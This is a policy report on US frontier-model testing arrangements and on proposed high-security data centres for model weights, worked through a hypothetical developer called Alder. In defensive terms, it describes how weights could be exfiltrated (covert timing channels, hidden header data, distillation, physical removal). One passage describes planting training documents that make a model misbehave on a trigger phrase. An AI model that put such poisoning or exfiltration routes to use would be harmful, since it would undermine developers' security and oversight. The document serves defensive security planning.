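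The order makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, permitted use and nondisclosure, but does not spell them out. A standard set of terms would help Alder more than OpenAI, whose lawyers could probably negotiate them anyway. The terms matter because federal systems would hold sensitive details about several companies' models, and the Research Service warns that this collection could attract attackers. It also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and earlier tests.

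The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. Alder might want to be one so that it could use a stronger rival's model to search its own systems for flaws. Under the order, early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen critical infrastructure. Alder could argue for a place under the first purpose, but it does not operate critical infrastructure as a water company or rural hospital does.

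Section 3 ends by ruling out its use as authority to require a licence, permit or clearance before release. Alder could therefore ignore the whole process and publish its model. Reviewers would then see only cautious developers' models, unless careless developers had another reason to take part, such as the hope of government contracts.

The ban on licensing applies only to what agencies do under that section. The Research Service notes that the administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that skips the voluntary review can't be sure that the government won't restrict its model.

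Three days after the order, the president issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which comes closer to supplying security. It directs the NSA and other agencies to work with industry on protecting data centres and advanced AI technology. According to the Research Service, this could include shared information, joint testing and technical support, all of which would help a company trying to reach a higher RAND security level. But the memorandum also directs them to work with industry on making the best models widely available to national security staff, so the agencies have a reason to help the companies whose models they want to use.

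### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their deadline of 1 August 2026. On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary tests were ready, according to Reuters' *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The official did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. The White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

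The government invited Anthropic to a meeting about the tests the next day. The Information reported that OpenAI and Google were also invited, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the tests at the White House a week earlier. None of the companies named in these reports is a new entrant. Officials may have started with the companies that had the most capable models and planned to bring in others later. But a developer that wasn't invited had no document explaining how to apply, what access to prepare or how the government would protect its model.

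The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, as CBS News noted in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project had sued for the papers under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. But the White House's cyber office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

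The government has good reasons to hide the questions in a hacking test, and perhaps the threshold, but those reasons don't cover an application procedure or a standard confidentiality agreement. If the White House published only those two things, Alder could decide whether to come forward, and an attacker would learn almost nothing.

### The NSA as author and judge of the standard

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the order lets the NSA's director both set the standard for a covered model and decide whether a particular model meets it. Liu adds that nobody outside the agency has the access and expertise to catch a mistake.

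The order's wording is loose enough to allow a milder reading. It directs several agencies to develop the benchmark and set the threshold, then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director in consultation with others. On either reading, the director has the final say, and the people he consults are also government officials.

If the benchmark underrates a model, its developer may release it widely and leave the weights badly protected. AISI's work on token caps showed how easily this can happen. If the benchmark overrates a model, Alder could be delayed by a month, and the order provides no appeal. Testers still disagree about how to judge agents. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press for *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that older tests looked only at the final result, such as a correctly booked flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way. Because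 the benchmark is classified, outside researchers could not point out faults of this kind in it.

The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres. These institutions, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work under long-term government contracts. They have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

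These assessors would be independent of AI companies but much less independent of the NSA, because their contracts come from the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of. They could still find technical errors, such as a scoring rule that counts a successful attack as a failure, but they would be less likely to tell their main customer that it had set the threshold in the wrong place. Adding another assessor also takes time, as the Federation admits, and a 30-day review leaves little time for it. The assessors could avoid this delay by checking the benchmark once, before the agencies use it, and leaving individual models to the NSA.

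### NIST's open evaluation platform

One American testing service, NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), does accept applications. The platform launched in July 2026 and runs models on test data their developers have never seen. Organisations and individuals can take part if they accept the rules, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Some will supply data and tasks, and others will submit models. A model qualifies if it works with the platform's software interface and meets the evaluation criteria, according to NIST's *AITE FAQ*.

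Alder could therefore write to the address NIST gives and ask to join. NIST mentions no fee in its statement of who may take part, but the separate participation agreement might add costs or other terms. Alder would also need engineers to connect its model to the platform.

The difficulty is that the platform began with tests that NIST presents as measures of performance, meant to help developers compare their models with others. The first round tested vision-language models, which work with images as well as text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. A good genomics score would not show whether Alder's model refuses to help a bioterrorist, and a text-only language model could not enter the first round.

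NIST's road map for the platform has an eventual target of hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields. Outsiders may supply the data, so a security firm could in principle offer a set of hacking tasks. But the *AITE Overview* states that NIST posts every system's results with the name of the organisation that submitted it. Thieves would learn from published hacking results which small company had a model worth stealing. Publicity suits ordinary performance tests much better, and those tests give a new developer a government measurement that it can show to customers, which AISI does not provide.

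A developer submitting a model also has to consider how well its weights will be protected. NIST promises to protect models and data as controlled unclassified information, the government's category for material that is sensitive but unclassified. This category sets rules for handling information and does not correspond to any of RAND's levels. In the road map, data security good enough for controlled operational data is a goal for the finished platform. An entrant with valuable weights would want to know how much of that protection is already in place, and whether it could keep the weights on its own systems and let NIST query the model remotely.

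### Money, directors and the White House

CAISSI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget according to the Associated Press. That is very little for testing agents. At the hypothetical price used earlier for AISI's cyber tasks, testing one model with a high cap could cost up to $390,000, and 25 such tests would use up almost the whole budget before salaries. Companies may pay to run their own models, but CAISSI needs hosting for open-weight ones. The NSA's share of the work doesn't come out of CAISSI's budget. The executive order provided no new money, so agencies have to carry it out from existing budgets.

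The office has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. The replacement was presumably Chris Fall, whom NIST named as director when it announced the May agreements. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director, and other staff have left.

By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISSI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and it still wasn't publishing its research in November. Companies with agreements may lose little from this, since they can learn their own test results privately, but developers without agreements had only the published work to learn from.

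In October the White House was planning to move three senior officials there from CAISSI, according to a report by The Information that CNA carried in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISSI. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

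Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress a finding to please the technology industry. They want technical experts to make decisions involving cyberattacks and biological weapons, without regard to party. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, also objects to treating model safety purely as a matter of national security. He believes this favours secrecy and pushes aside the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

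Supporters of the move argue that a small office deep inside the Commerce Department is easy to ignore, and that staff working near the president could gain influence and perhaps a bigger budget. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions.

No one has reported that the White House altered a test result. But while CAISSI publishes nothing, outsiders could not detect it if it happened, and developers would have no independent record to cite if officials treated their model unfairly. Resuming publication would answer much of the criticism, whichever part of the government the officials work in. Congress sets CAISSI's budget, so access to the president would increase its funding only if he asked for more and Congress agreed. New developers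 have an extra reason for concern because the White House already listens to the largest companies.

Six of those companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role that leaves for government testers. The government may end up offering the six signatories a second or third opinion. Alder has no auditor and could benefit more from CAISSI's time, but it has less to offer an office that wants to study the best models in the world.

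### Bills to fund the centre or make review compulsory

Two bills in the House of Representatives would change this system. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants to give the centre a basis in law and a larger budget, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants to make testing compulsory through the American AI Security Act, which he introduced with the New York Republican Mike Lawler, according to MeriTalk.

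| | Obernolte's bill | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The Commerce Department's centre, renamed the Center for AI Security and Innovation | The NSA, under regulations from the Commerce Department |
| Main provision | Authorises $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Requires a review before first release and after substantial changes |
| Dangers covered | The centre's existing field | Serious cyber threats; chemical, biological and radiological weapons |
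| Last reported step | House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026 | Referred to two House committees after its introduction on 10 November 2026 |

Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's duties. He proposed raising it to $100 million, which would have put the centre's budget above AISI's, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit on how many top technical experts the centre could hire. The bill would only authorise the $20 million, and Congress would have to provide the money in a separate law each year.

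More money would make it easier for CAISSI to test smaller developers' models, but the reported provisions do not require the centre to do so. It could spend all the extra money on longer tests of the same five companies' models. Lawmakers could help entrants by reserving some test slots for them, or by requiring the centre to publish an application procedure and its reasons for refusing a developer.

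Under Gottheimer's bill, any developer with a covered model would have to give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The review would last 30 days, and the government could extend it by another 30. The developer would then generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

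That last rule protects Alder from waiting indefinitely, but it could also let dangerous models reach the public untested. For illustration, suppose the NSA has four teams and each review takes one team 30 days. The teams can complete about 48 reviews a year. If ten developers each submit six new or substantially changed models, the NSA receives 60, and about 12 are released without a finished review. If every review needed the full 60 days, the teams would finish only about 24 and miss about 36. The NSA would probably review the best-known models first, so the models it missed would often come from new developers.

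The two bills do not fit together well, because Obernolte's would give more money to the Commerce Department's testers while Gottheimer's would give the compulsory reviews to the NSA. A law that required reviews without funding reviewers would lengthen the wait for them. Gottheimer argues that outside testing firms lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviewers. But the government also lacks capacity, and money could solve that problem for either the firms or the government.

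Obernolte is also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a draft that would cover the centre's legal basis, set rules on frontier model safety and override many state AI laws. Overriding state laws could draw opposition from people who don't object to the centre.

In mid-November, Gottheimer was already talking about what the next Congress might pass. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not enacted by then lapses. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it and take it through committee again.

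## Proposals for a government-owned data centre secure against states

A developer whose model is found to be dangerous in testing needs a safe place to keep it. IFP argues that no existing data centre can make full use of a frontier model while defending it against the most capable states, and that private companies are unlikely to build one without government help. It wants the United States to build and own such data centres. RAND has designed a more limited facility that would run finished models but not train new ones. Both proposals aim for SL5, the highest level on RAND's security scale, and neither has been built.

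### A study, small pilots and then full-size sites

Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of weight security, wrote the IFP plan, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. It proposes that the White House coordinate a two- to three-year programme across the defence, energy, commerce and intelligence agencies. The programme would have the means of reaching SL5 ready before anyone decides to use them. The government could later require developers to adopt them, pay developers to do so, or leave the choice to developers.

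The first step is a feasibility study by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the Departments of Defense and Energy. They would look for existing buildings to convert, write detailed construction requirements and work out who has the legal authority to run the site. Conversion may be a poor option. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) report that draws on 21 security experts, concludes that building protection in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later.

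Next, the Defense or Energy Department would pay for small pilot sites. These would run models but not do pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Engineers would use the pilots to test SL5 equipment, train staff and find design faults before anyone pays for a large site. The pilots would also run sensitive work for government agencies, so developers would compete with those agencies for racks from the start.

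The last step is full-scale construction, which IFP expects to cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the sites and public-private partnerships would run them, much as at Energy Department national laboratories such as Los Alamos, where the government owns the buildings and a contractor employs the scientists. This could ease hiring, because contractors aren't bound by the civil service pay that has made it hard for AISI to compete with AI companies. Only vetted people needed to run a site could enter it.

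IFP does not break down the cost, so it is unclear how much would pay for security and how much for the chips and power that any large data centre needs. The total is large for a government programme but not for the data centre industry. IAPS reports that US operators plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

Parts of the plan would help even if nobody built the sites. The government has kept some of its anti-tamper technology to itself because it is sensitive, and IFP wants agencies to license or release it to chipmakers. IFP also suggests a reserve of critical AI components, modelled on the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, so that the government could equip a secure site quickly.

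### Shelter for a model already trained

IFP also suggests the pilots could serve as "emergency" facilities for models that turn out, after training, to need much stronger protection.

Suppose government testers find that Alder's new model can break into hospital networks while its weights are still secured only to SL2. Alder would copy the weights onto encrypted drives, send them under guard to the pilot data centre, and check that the model runs there. It would then have to erase every other copy, including backups, checkpoints saved during training and copies on rented machines, because any that remained could still be stolen.

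A small pilot could hold several such models. If each chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, five chips can store one terabyte of weights, though running the model takes more. Serving the public would require more chips for each additional group of users. Alder would therefore lose most of its income from the model unless it kept another copy running elsewhere, and that copy would need the same protection. The shelter suits a model that Alder has agreed to withhold or to offer only to a few users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

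Moving the weights after training leaves them exposed for a while, but it would still remove most of the risk of theft. Suppose Alder's model becomes dangerous 20 days before training ends, testing then takes 30 days, and the move takes another 14. The dangerous weights are exposed for 64 days. At the 15% yearly chance of theft used earlier for Alder at SL2, the chance of theft in that time is just under 3%, compared with about 16% if the weights stayed at SL2 for a full year after training. This assumes that thieves wouldn't rush to act once they heard about the test result.

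The calculation also assumes that a place is ready when Alder needs it. IFP does not say who would decide which models to admit, who would pay to host them or when a developer could remove its model. Alder would need these terms settled before the emergency, since two months of contract negotiations would double the exposure.

### RAND's design for running finished models

*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, which RAND published in August 2026, describes a facility designed for this kind of work, called a secure inference data centre. RAND says that builders could start building one today with proven technology. This is surprising because RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024. The likely explanation is that the new design gives up most of what an ordinary data centre does.

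*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides from March 2026, shows how designers plan such a building. It appears to describe the same project, and Comer works at RAND. Comer and Young used a method that engineers developed to prevent accidents, which starts from the losses that must never happen rather than from a list of known attacks. They listed every step in running an AI data centre, cut every step and feature they could do without, set rules for what remained, and then repeated the process.

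Comer and Young compare their proposed data centre to a factory. It works intermittently, and its users accept delays. It runs fixed software on special-purpose equipment, has no ordinary networking, and admits few people and few deliveries. They also concluded that most developers' current approach, adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre, can provide only limited security.

RAND's design divides the site into separate sections, connects them with one-way links, and uses mathematical proof to check the rules for passing data between them. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security engineers from AI laboratories, government and data centre companies, has drafted a standard for a similar purpose. In it, Thiergart and colleagues describe "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas that contain everything with direct access to the weights. The following sketch combines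 ideas from both to show how a site might handle Alder's model.

Alder delivers the weights on encrypted drives. A loading machine checks the weights' digital signature, which would reveal any change made in transit, and sends them over a one-way link to the section with the AI chips. Under the Task Force's rules, the chips themselves decrypt the weights, so the ordinary computers around them never hold a readable copy. Staff then destroy the drives.

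When a user sends a request, a receiving machine reduces it to plain text in a fixed format and passes it inward over another one-way link. A small checking device discards anything that breaks the format, and the request then joins a queue. The model's answer goes to an output section that has no access to the weights, where a program removes the model's private reasoning and pads the answer to a standard length. A third one-way link carries the answer out at a limited speed, and the user may have to wait several minutes for it.

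Dividing the data centre into sections limits what an intruder can gain. Someone who takes over the machine that receives questions can read them but can't reach the weights from there. This protection weakens whenever two sections share something, such as a power supply or an administrator's password.

The one-way links are called data diodes. One common type is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a light detector at the other, so no software fault can make data flow backwards. A thief can't pull weights out through the inward link, and an attacker can't use the outward link to send commands to malicious software already inside the site.

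Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program or circuit meets its specification for every possible input. Ordinary testing tries only some inputs, so an attacker can look for one that the testers missed. A malformed request could not take control of a verified checking device, provided that its designers specified the right behaviour and the factory built the chip they designed. Such proofs are practical only for small components, which explains why RAND wants so few features. The largest AI companies' software can run to billions of lines, according to IFP.

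An attacker can still use the site as a customer would and copy the model by distillation. The diodes also can't filter out answers in which malicious software has hidden a piece of the weights. The amount of data that leaves the site therefore matters a great deal.

RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. An agent that browses the web, for example, must constantly exchange data with the outside, and the limited links would make it very slow. Alder also could not fix a fault in its model and have the new version running the same day. RAND instead recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

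### How slowly data must leave

The cap on outgoing data that RAND lists among its SL4 measures works because weights are far larger than answers. The time a thief needs is simple to calculate:

time to copy = size of weights ÷ outbound rate

Sending out one terabyte takes about 12 days at 1 megabyte a second and about three years at 10 kilobytes a second. A stricter cap also leaves less bandwidth for customers. If a token of text takes four bytes and each user receives 50 tokens a second, that is 200 bytes a second per user.

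| Outbound cap | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time if the thief shrinks it to a quarter | Users who can receive answers at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days | 3 days | 5,000 |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3 years | 10 months | 50 |

The third column allows for compression. Many developers store each weight as a 16-bit number, and a thief could round it to four bits. The copied model would usually be somewhat worse but could still be dangerous. The times are for a thief who uses the whole link day and night without anyone noticing that legitimate users have stopped getting answers. A careful thief would use a small share of the link and need longer.

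A limit on the data that can leave by cable does not prevent physical theft. A technician could carry out one terabyte in minutes on a memory card the size of a fingernail. The Task Force's standard therefore requires interlocking doors, a ban on wireless devices and at least two authorised people present at all times.

Information can also leave in ways that the cap doesn't count. Malicious software could encode a message in the timing of packets, by sending them slightly early or late, or hide data in the headers used to deliver them. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a gateway that would remove such hidden signals. Taps on every outside cable would also record a digital fingerprint of the traffic, so that an auditor could later demand to see what was sent. They designed the equipment to check compliance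 with international AI agreements, but it could also guard an enclave. They estimate that a small team would need a few months to build a demonstration device.

Chips also give off radio signals that reveal some of what they are doing. The Task Force would put the racks that handle protected models in metal enclosures that weaken those signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

The size advantage may be much smaller for a new developer. If Alder made its model by adapting an open-weight one, a thief could download the original and would need to steal only Alder's changes. If those changes came to 10 gigabytes, copying them out at the slower cap would take 12 days instead of three years. The Task Force acknowledges that its cap works only when the weights are much larger than the outputs the site must send, and says a site needs other controls when they are not.

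The cap only has to hold until the stolen model would no longer be much use, so three years may be longer than necessary for a model that free alternatives will overtake in one. The Task Force's standard ties the cap to the model's size and the expected attacker, but lists the exact threshold among its open questions.

### Why training is harder to enclose

Running a finished model requires one set of programs, a fixed set of weights and a stream of short messages, whereas training requires frequent changes to the programs, a large workforce and enormous amounts of outside data.

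Researchers will probably find the restrictions on code the hardest to accept. During development, they may change a training program many times a day. The Task Force's standard forbids interactive coding inside a Weight Enclave and requires every program to pass testing and be digitally signed before it runs there. If approval took a day, an experiment that needed 30 rounds of changes would take at least a month.

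Thiergart and colleagues try to keep fast-moving work away from the protected weights. Researchers could run unreviewed code in confined machines on a wider network, which would be cut off from the internet but have looser rules than the enclave. This fits Nevo's view that most laboratory work doesn't need direct access to the full weights. But the final training run and any experiment on the full model would still have to take place inside the enclave.

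Training clusters also break down often. A cluster may contain hundreds of thousands of chips, and in the largest AI data centres hardware fails every day, sometimes every hour (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*). One failure can stop a run that takes weeks. Repairs require people, and the Task Force would let only staff with its highest level of clearance enter unescorted. At an inference site, by contrast, an operator could leave a broken rack until the next scheduled visit while the other racks kept answering requests.

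An attacker can also use outside data to plant documents that teach a model to misbehave when it encounters a certain phrase. These documents can change the model's weights and so affect later users, whereas a malicious request to a finished model can cause a bad answer but leaves the weights unchanged. The Task Force would hold all incoming data in a separate area for screening, but admits that the best available screening fails against sophisticated attackers.

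Spreading the work over several sites makes the problem worse. Under the Task Force's standard, each enclave must be in a single facility and can't have a network connection to another. Any transfer too large for the data cap must travel on encrypted drives. The Task Force speculates that some types of training could work with one exchange of drives a day, but says that training across distant sites may prove infeasible under the rule.

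The American nuclear weapons laboratories have shown that sites can train a model together without sharing their secret data. Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore each trained a prototype on their own data and then averaged the results, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*. The method, called federated learning, keeps the data where it is and sends the updated weights between sites. This suits sites with secret data, but not a developer trying to protect its weights, because every round sends out a complete copy of them. At 1 megabyte a second, exchanging one terabyte of weights would also take 12 days per round.

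A training site must also protect the methods that produce a good model. RAND's study of algorithmic secrets, mentioned earlier, gives these methods a separate five-level scale and lists 44 routes of attack. A cap on outgoing data can't protect methods that researchers remember.

### What a new developer would get

IFP's pilots would do little for Alder during the months it spends building its model. Alder would have to train the model somewhere else, perhaps in a commercial data centre at SL3, and move the weights at the end. The pilots would then protect a finished model that few people may use, but not the partly trained copies. They also wouldn't give Alder any computing power for training, which may be what it lacks most.

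A full-size site would help new developers more, but its early places might go to its industry partners. IFP expects frontier laboratories, chipmakers and cloud companies to help design and build the site, and they would probably want to use it. If the operators instead gave priority to dangerous, poorly protected models, a new developer at SL2 would rank above a large company already close to SL4.

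Even so, the government has good reasons to supply some of this protection. The Task Force wants security features built into AI chips, which takes years of work with the chipmaker before production starts. Nvidia has a strong incentive to listen to a government or a customer that buys a hundred thousand chips. Alder has no such influence and must buy whatever chips are on sale.

Some of the protection is available only to the government and its contractors, including a class of encryption equipment that the NSA certifies and a programme for buying chips from trusted factories. A company also can't investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can. The Task Force's standard includes a private version of the US security clearance form, but Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting will be enough to stop a state from placing or recruiting an insider.

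Alder could benefit from these things without moving into a government building. The government could vet the handful of employees with direct access to the weights, or lend Alder certified encryption equipment under a contract. Neither would bring Alder to SL5, but Alder could have both years before a new data centre opened.

### Objections to a government site

Government ownership doesn't guarantee security. IAPS notes that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. A site that held several companies' best models would also be a more valuable target than any one company. RAND addresses the first problem with a diode, which blocks traffic even if the people who run it are careless. IFP would add the quarterly attacks by intelligence agencies described earlier, which would at least show whether the site was as secure as intended.

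Thiergart's doubts about government practice included the difficulty of getting engineers to move to a remote data centre. Her group's standard partly addresses this by allowing an office in San Francisco to join the isolated network over encrypted links, if the office meets the same physical rules as the data centre. Two encryption devices from different suppliers would protect each link, so that one faulty product would not expose the traffic. But the Task Force isn't sure that any long-distance link can withstand an attack by a leading state.

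Alder would also have to trust the operator. Guo and Tomlinson describe a "Trust Dilemma" in shared AI data centres, where users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators want to protect the site from both. They recommend confidential computing, which could reduce the need for trust because the chips would process data in a protected area that the operator can't read. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, says that confidential computing was not designed for sustained attack by highly capable adversaries. Nvidia's current Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a separate processor for part of this protection, according to the Task Force, and the manufacturer's security claims exclude physical attack.

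*AI Security Priorities* proposes a different solution, the secure weight module. This tamper-resistant device would store the weights and do all the computing with them, connecting to the outside only through a minimal interface for requests and answers. The protected area would be a box rather than a building, and Alder could perhaps install it in a data centre of its choice. Like the building, the module is still hypothetical, and a large model would probably need many modules with secure connections between them.

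RAND and the Task Force also seem to disagree about how soon anyone could reach SL5. RAND says a suitable inference site could go ahead today, while the Task Force lists missing chip features and aims for 2028 or 2029. Both can be right, because RAND's site would do a much narrower job and give almost no one access to its chips. However, no one has tested that claim in a working building, and RAND itself wants stakeholders to start with detailed designs and prototypes.

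### Standards and funding by December 2026

NIST has begun to write the guidance for AI data centres that the Trump administration called for in its AI Action Plan. It published a draft, SP 800-239 by Guo and Tomlinson, in July 2026 and accepted comments until 25 September. The draft divides a data centre into areas for computing, storage, outside access and management, and describes the threats to each. Its suggested protections include closer monitoring, constant identity checks and human approval before a model goes into use. It mentions that some high-security sites can limit the speed of incoming and outgoing data, but doesn't give a figure.

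The draft covers only the computing environment. NIST has left buildings, staff, power systems and suppliers to a separate project, and the draft does not set a pass mark like those on RAND's scale. Alder could use it to draw up questions for a data centre operator, but not to determine whether a site would keep out a foreign intelligence service.

The guidance is voluntary. The law firm Wiley Rein points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that federal contracts have turned other NIST guidance into requirements, and thinks the same could happen here. It also finds that the draft puts more burden on operators than on developers who rent space from them. That would suit an entrant with few security staff, although operators would presumably pass on the cost.

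The Task Force's standard is closer to a building plan. It assumes an attacker with up to $1 billion and several years, and concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as chips and shielded buildings. The Task Force wants a laboratory to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It also wants each company's security chief to certify the company's sites, and admits this may give less assurance than a government inspection.

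According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Thiergart's team at the Task Force is building prototypes of mock SL5 data centres with frontier laboratories. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says the Task Force's backers expect that, without a special effort, SL5 will arrive only after AI systems can automate AI research. The standard is mainly intended for that situation, so the timetable is tight.

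Press coverage up to December 2026 reports no government funding for an SL5 pilot, though it could have missed a classified programme or a small item in a defence budget. In May, IAPS's *After Mythos* was still urging American agencies to work with industry on a small secure inference pilot to test feasibility and cost. RAND's call for prototypes followed in August.

The American government has meanwhile paid for other secure computing. In June, NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, announced a cloud service with Amazon for secret nuclear information. A month later, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the two companies would run AI systems for intelligence and defence agencies in data centres with SCIF accreditation, the government's standard for rooms that hold intelligence secrets.

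These projects give the government and its contractors useful experience, but a site can meet the SCIF standard and still fall short of SL5. The Task Force starts from the SCIF rules and adds to them. For example, the SCIF rules require physically protected cables only for unencrypted traffic, whereas the Task Force wants them for all Weight Enclave traffic that leaves the secure area.

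## Company models on government computers and federal land

Governments already host AI companies with less protection than the proposed SL5 data centre would provide. The nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, runs an OpenAI model on one of its supercomputers. Britain gives start-ups free time on public supercomputers to train their own models. The US Department of Energy (DOE) plans to lease parts of its nuclear sites to companies that will build data centres there. IFP has proposed requiring companies that receive this kind of help to accept strict security in return.

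No public evidence shows that any of these arrangements protects a new developer's weights to anything near SL4 or SL5. Los Alamos probably comes closest, because its machine is on a classified network, but it hosts the model to serve government scientists.

| | Venado at Los Alamos | UK AI Research Resource | Special compute zones (proposed) | Data centres on DOE land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the machines | US government | Publicly funded | Private companies | Private companies |
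| Who can reach the weights | Probably the laboratory's administrators; scientists only send requests | The start-up and probably the machine's administrators | The developer and perhaps the site's operator | The developer and perhaps the site's operator |
| Security standard | Classified network; no RAND level given | Unclear | Existing federal standards, plus direct government help | No standard for weights announced |
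| Who gets in | OpenAI | Selected British start-ups | Leading laboratories and computing firms | Companies that can finance a site, and their tenants |

### OpenAI's models on Venado

In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to put o1 or another model in the same series on the Venado supercomputer, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*. In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. The laboratory called it the first use of these models for national security on a government computer like Venado.

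Researchers at three nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) share the machine. Their work includes studying how plutonium ages and finding safeguards against biological threats. OpenAI researchers with security clearances were to review proposed uses of the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*.

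Los Alamos did not say in August how the weights reached Venado. It had moved the computer to a classified network earlier that year, so someone probably carried the weights in on drives or sent them through a controlled transfer point. The laboratory didn't explain whether encryption hides the weights from its own administrators. Without such encryption, whoever manages the computer could copy them. OpenAI had worked with Los Alamos before and may be content to trust it, but a new developer whose whole value lies in one model would want the protection written into a contract.

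The arrangement was still running in early 2026. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (April 2026) describes a January visit during which scientists said they were increasingly relying on AI tools. It is unclear whether Los Alamos has since replaced o3 with one of OpenAI's stronger models. Each replacement would require moving another set of weights into the classified network.

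The barriers that keep government secrets inside a classified network also make it harder to take model weights out. But such a network does not necessarily meet SL5. Scientists at Livermore, in California, presumably use Venado over a long-distance link, and the SL5 Task Force doubts that any such link can withstand an attack by a leading state. The three laboratories also have far more staff than the handful of people RAND's design would admit.

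Venado also protects only the copy that is on it. OpenAI ran o3 for paying customers elsewhere, so a thief could attack a commercial data centre instead of Los Alamos. Suppose a copy of Alder's model would face a 0.5% chance of theft in a year on Venado and a 15% chance on Alder's own machines. If Alder kept copies in both places and the risks were independent, the chance of losing the weights would be 1 − 0.85 × 0.995, or 15.4%, slightly higher than without the Venado copy. Alder could reduce the chance to 0.5% only by erasing every other copy, which would leave three laboratories as its only customers.

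Venado has room for Alder's model. It has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, and if each has 100 gigabytes of fast memory, ten could hold a one-terabyte model. But Los Alamos wants the machine for weapons science and has no evident reason to lend part of it to a company whose model its scientists don't need. Alder would also need employees with security clearances if it wanted to oversee how the laboratories used its model, as OpenAI does.

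NNSA, which oversees Los Alamos, has commissioned two more supercomputers for the laboratory, Mission and Vision, from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (NNSA, 2026). They are due to be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028 (Bennet, 2026). They are meant for the laboratory's own scientists and engineers, so an outside developer would probably get onto them the way OpenAI got onto Venado, by having a model that the government wants to use.

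### British supercomputers for start-ups

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of public supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI, run by the University of Bristol, and Dawn. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* puts the investment in these two machines at about £350 million. Unlike Venado, both are open to companies that want to train their own models.

The largest awards to start-ups come through the Sovereign AI Unit, a £500 million UK government programme to support British AI companies. It offers each successful start-up up to 1 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one hour's use of one AI chip). The government announced the first six recipients in April 2026. Their fields include biological models, AI agents, engineering biology and national security, according to Computer Weekly.

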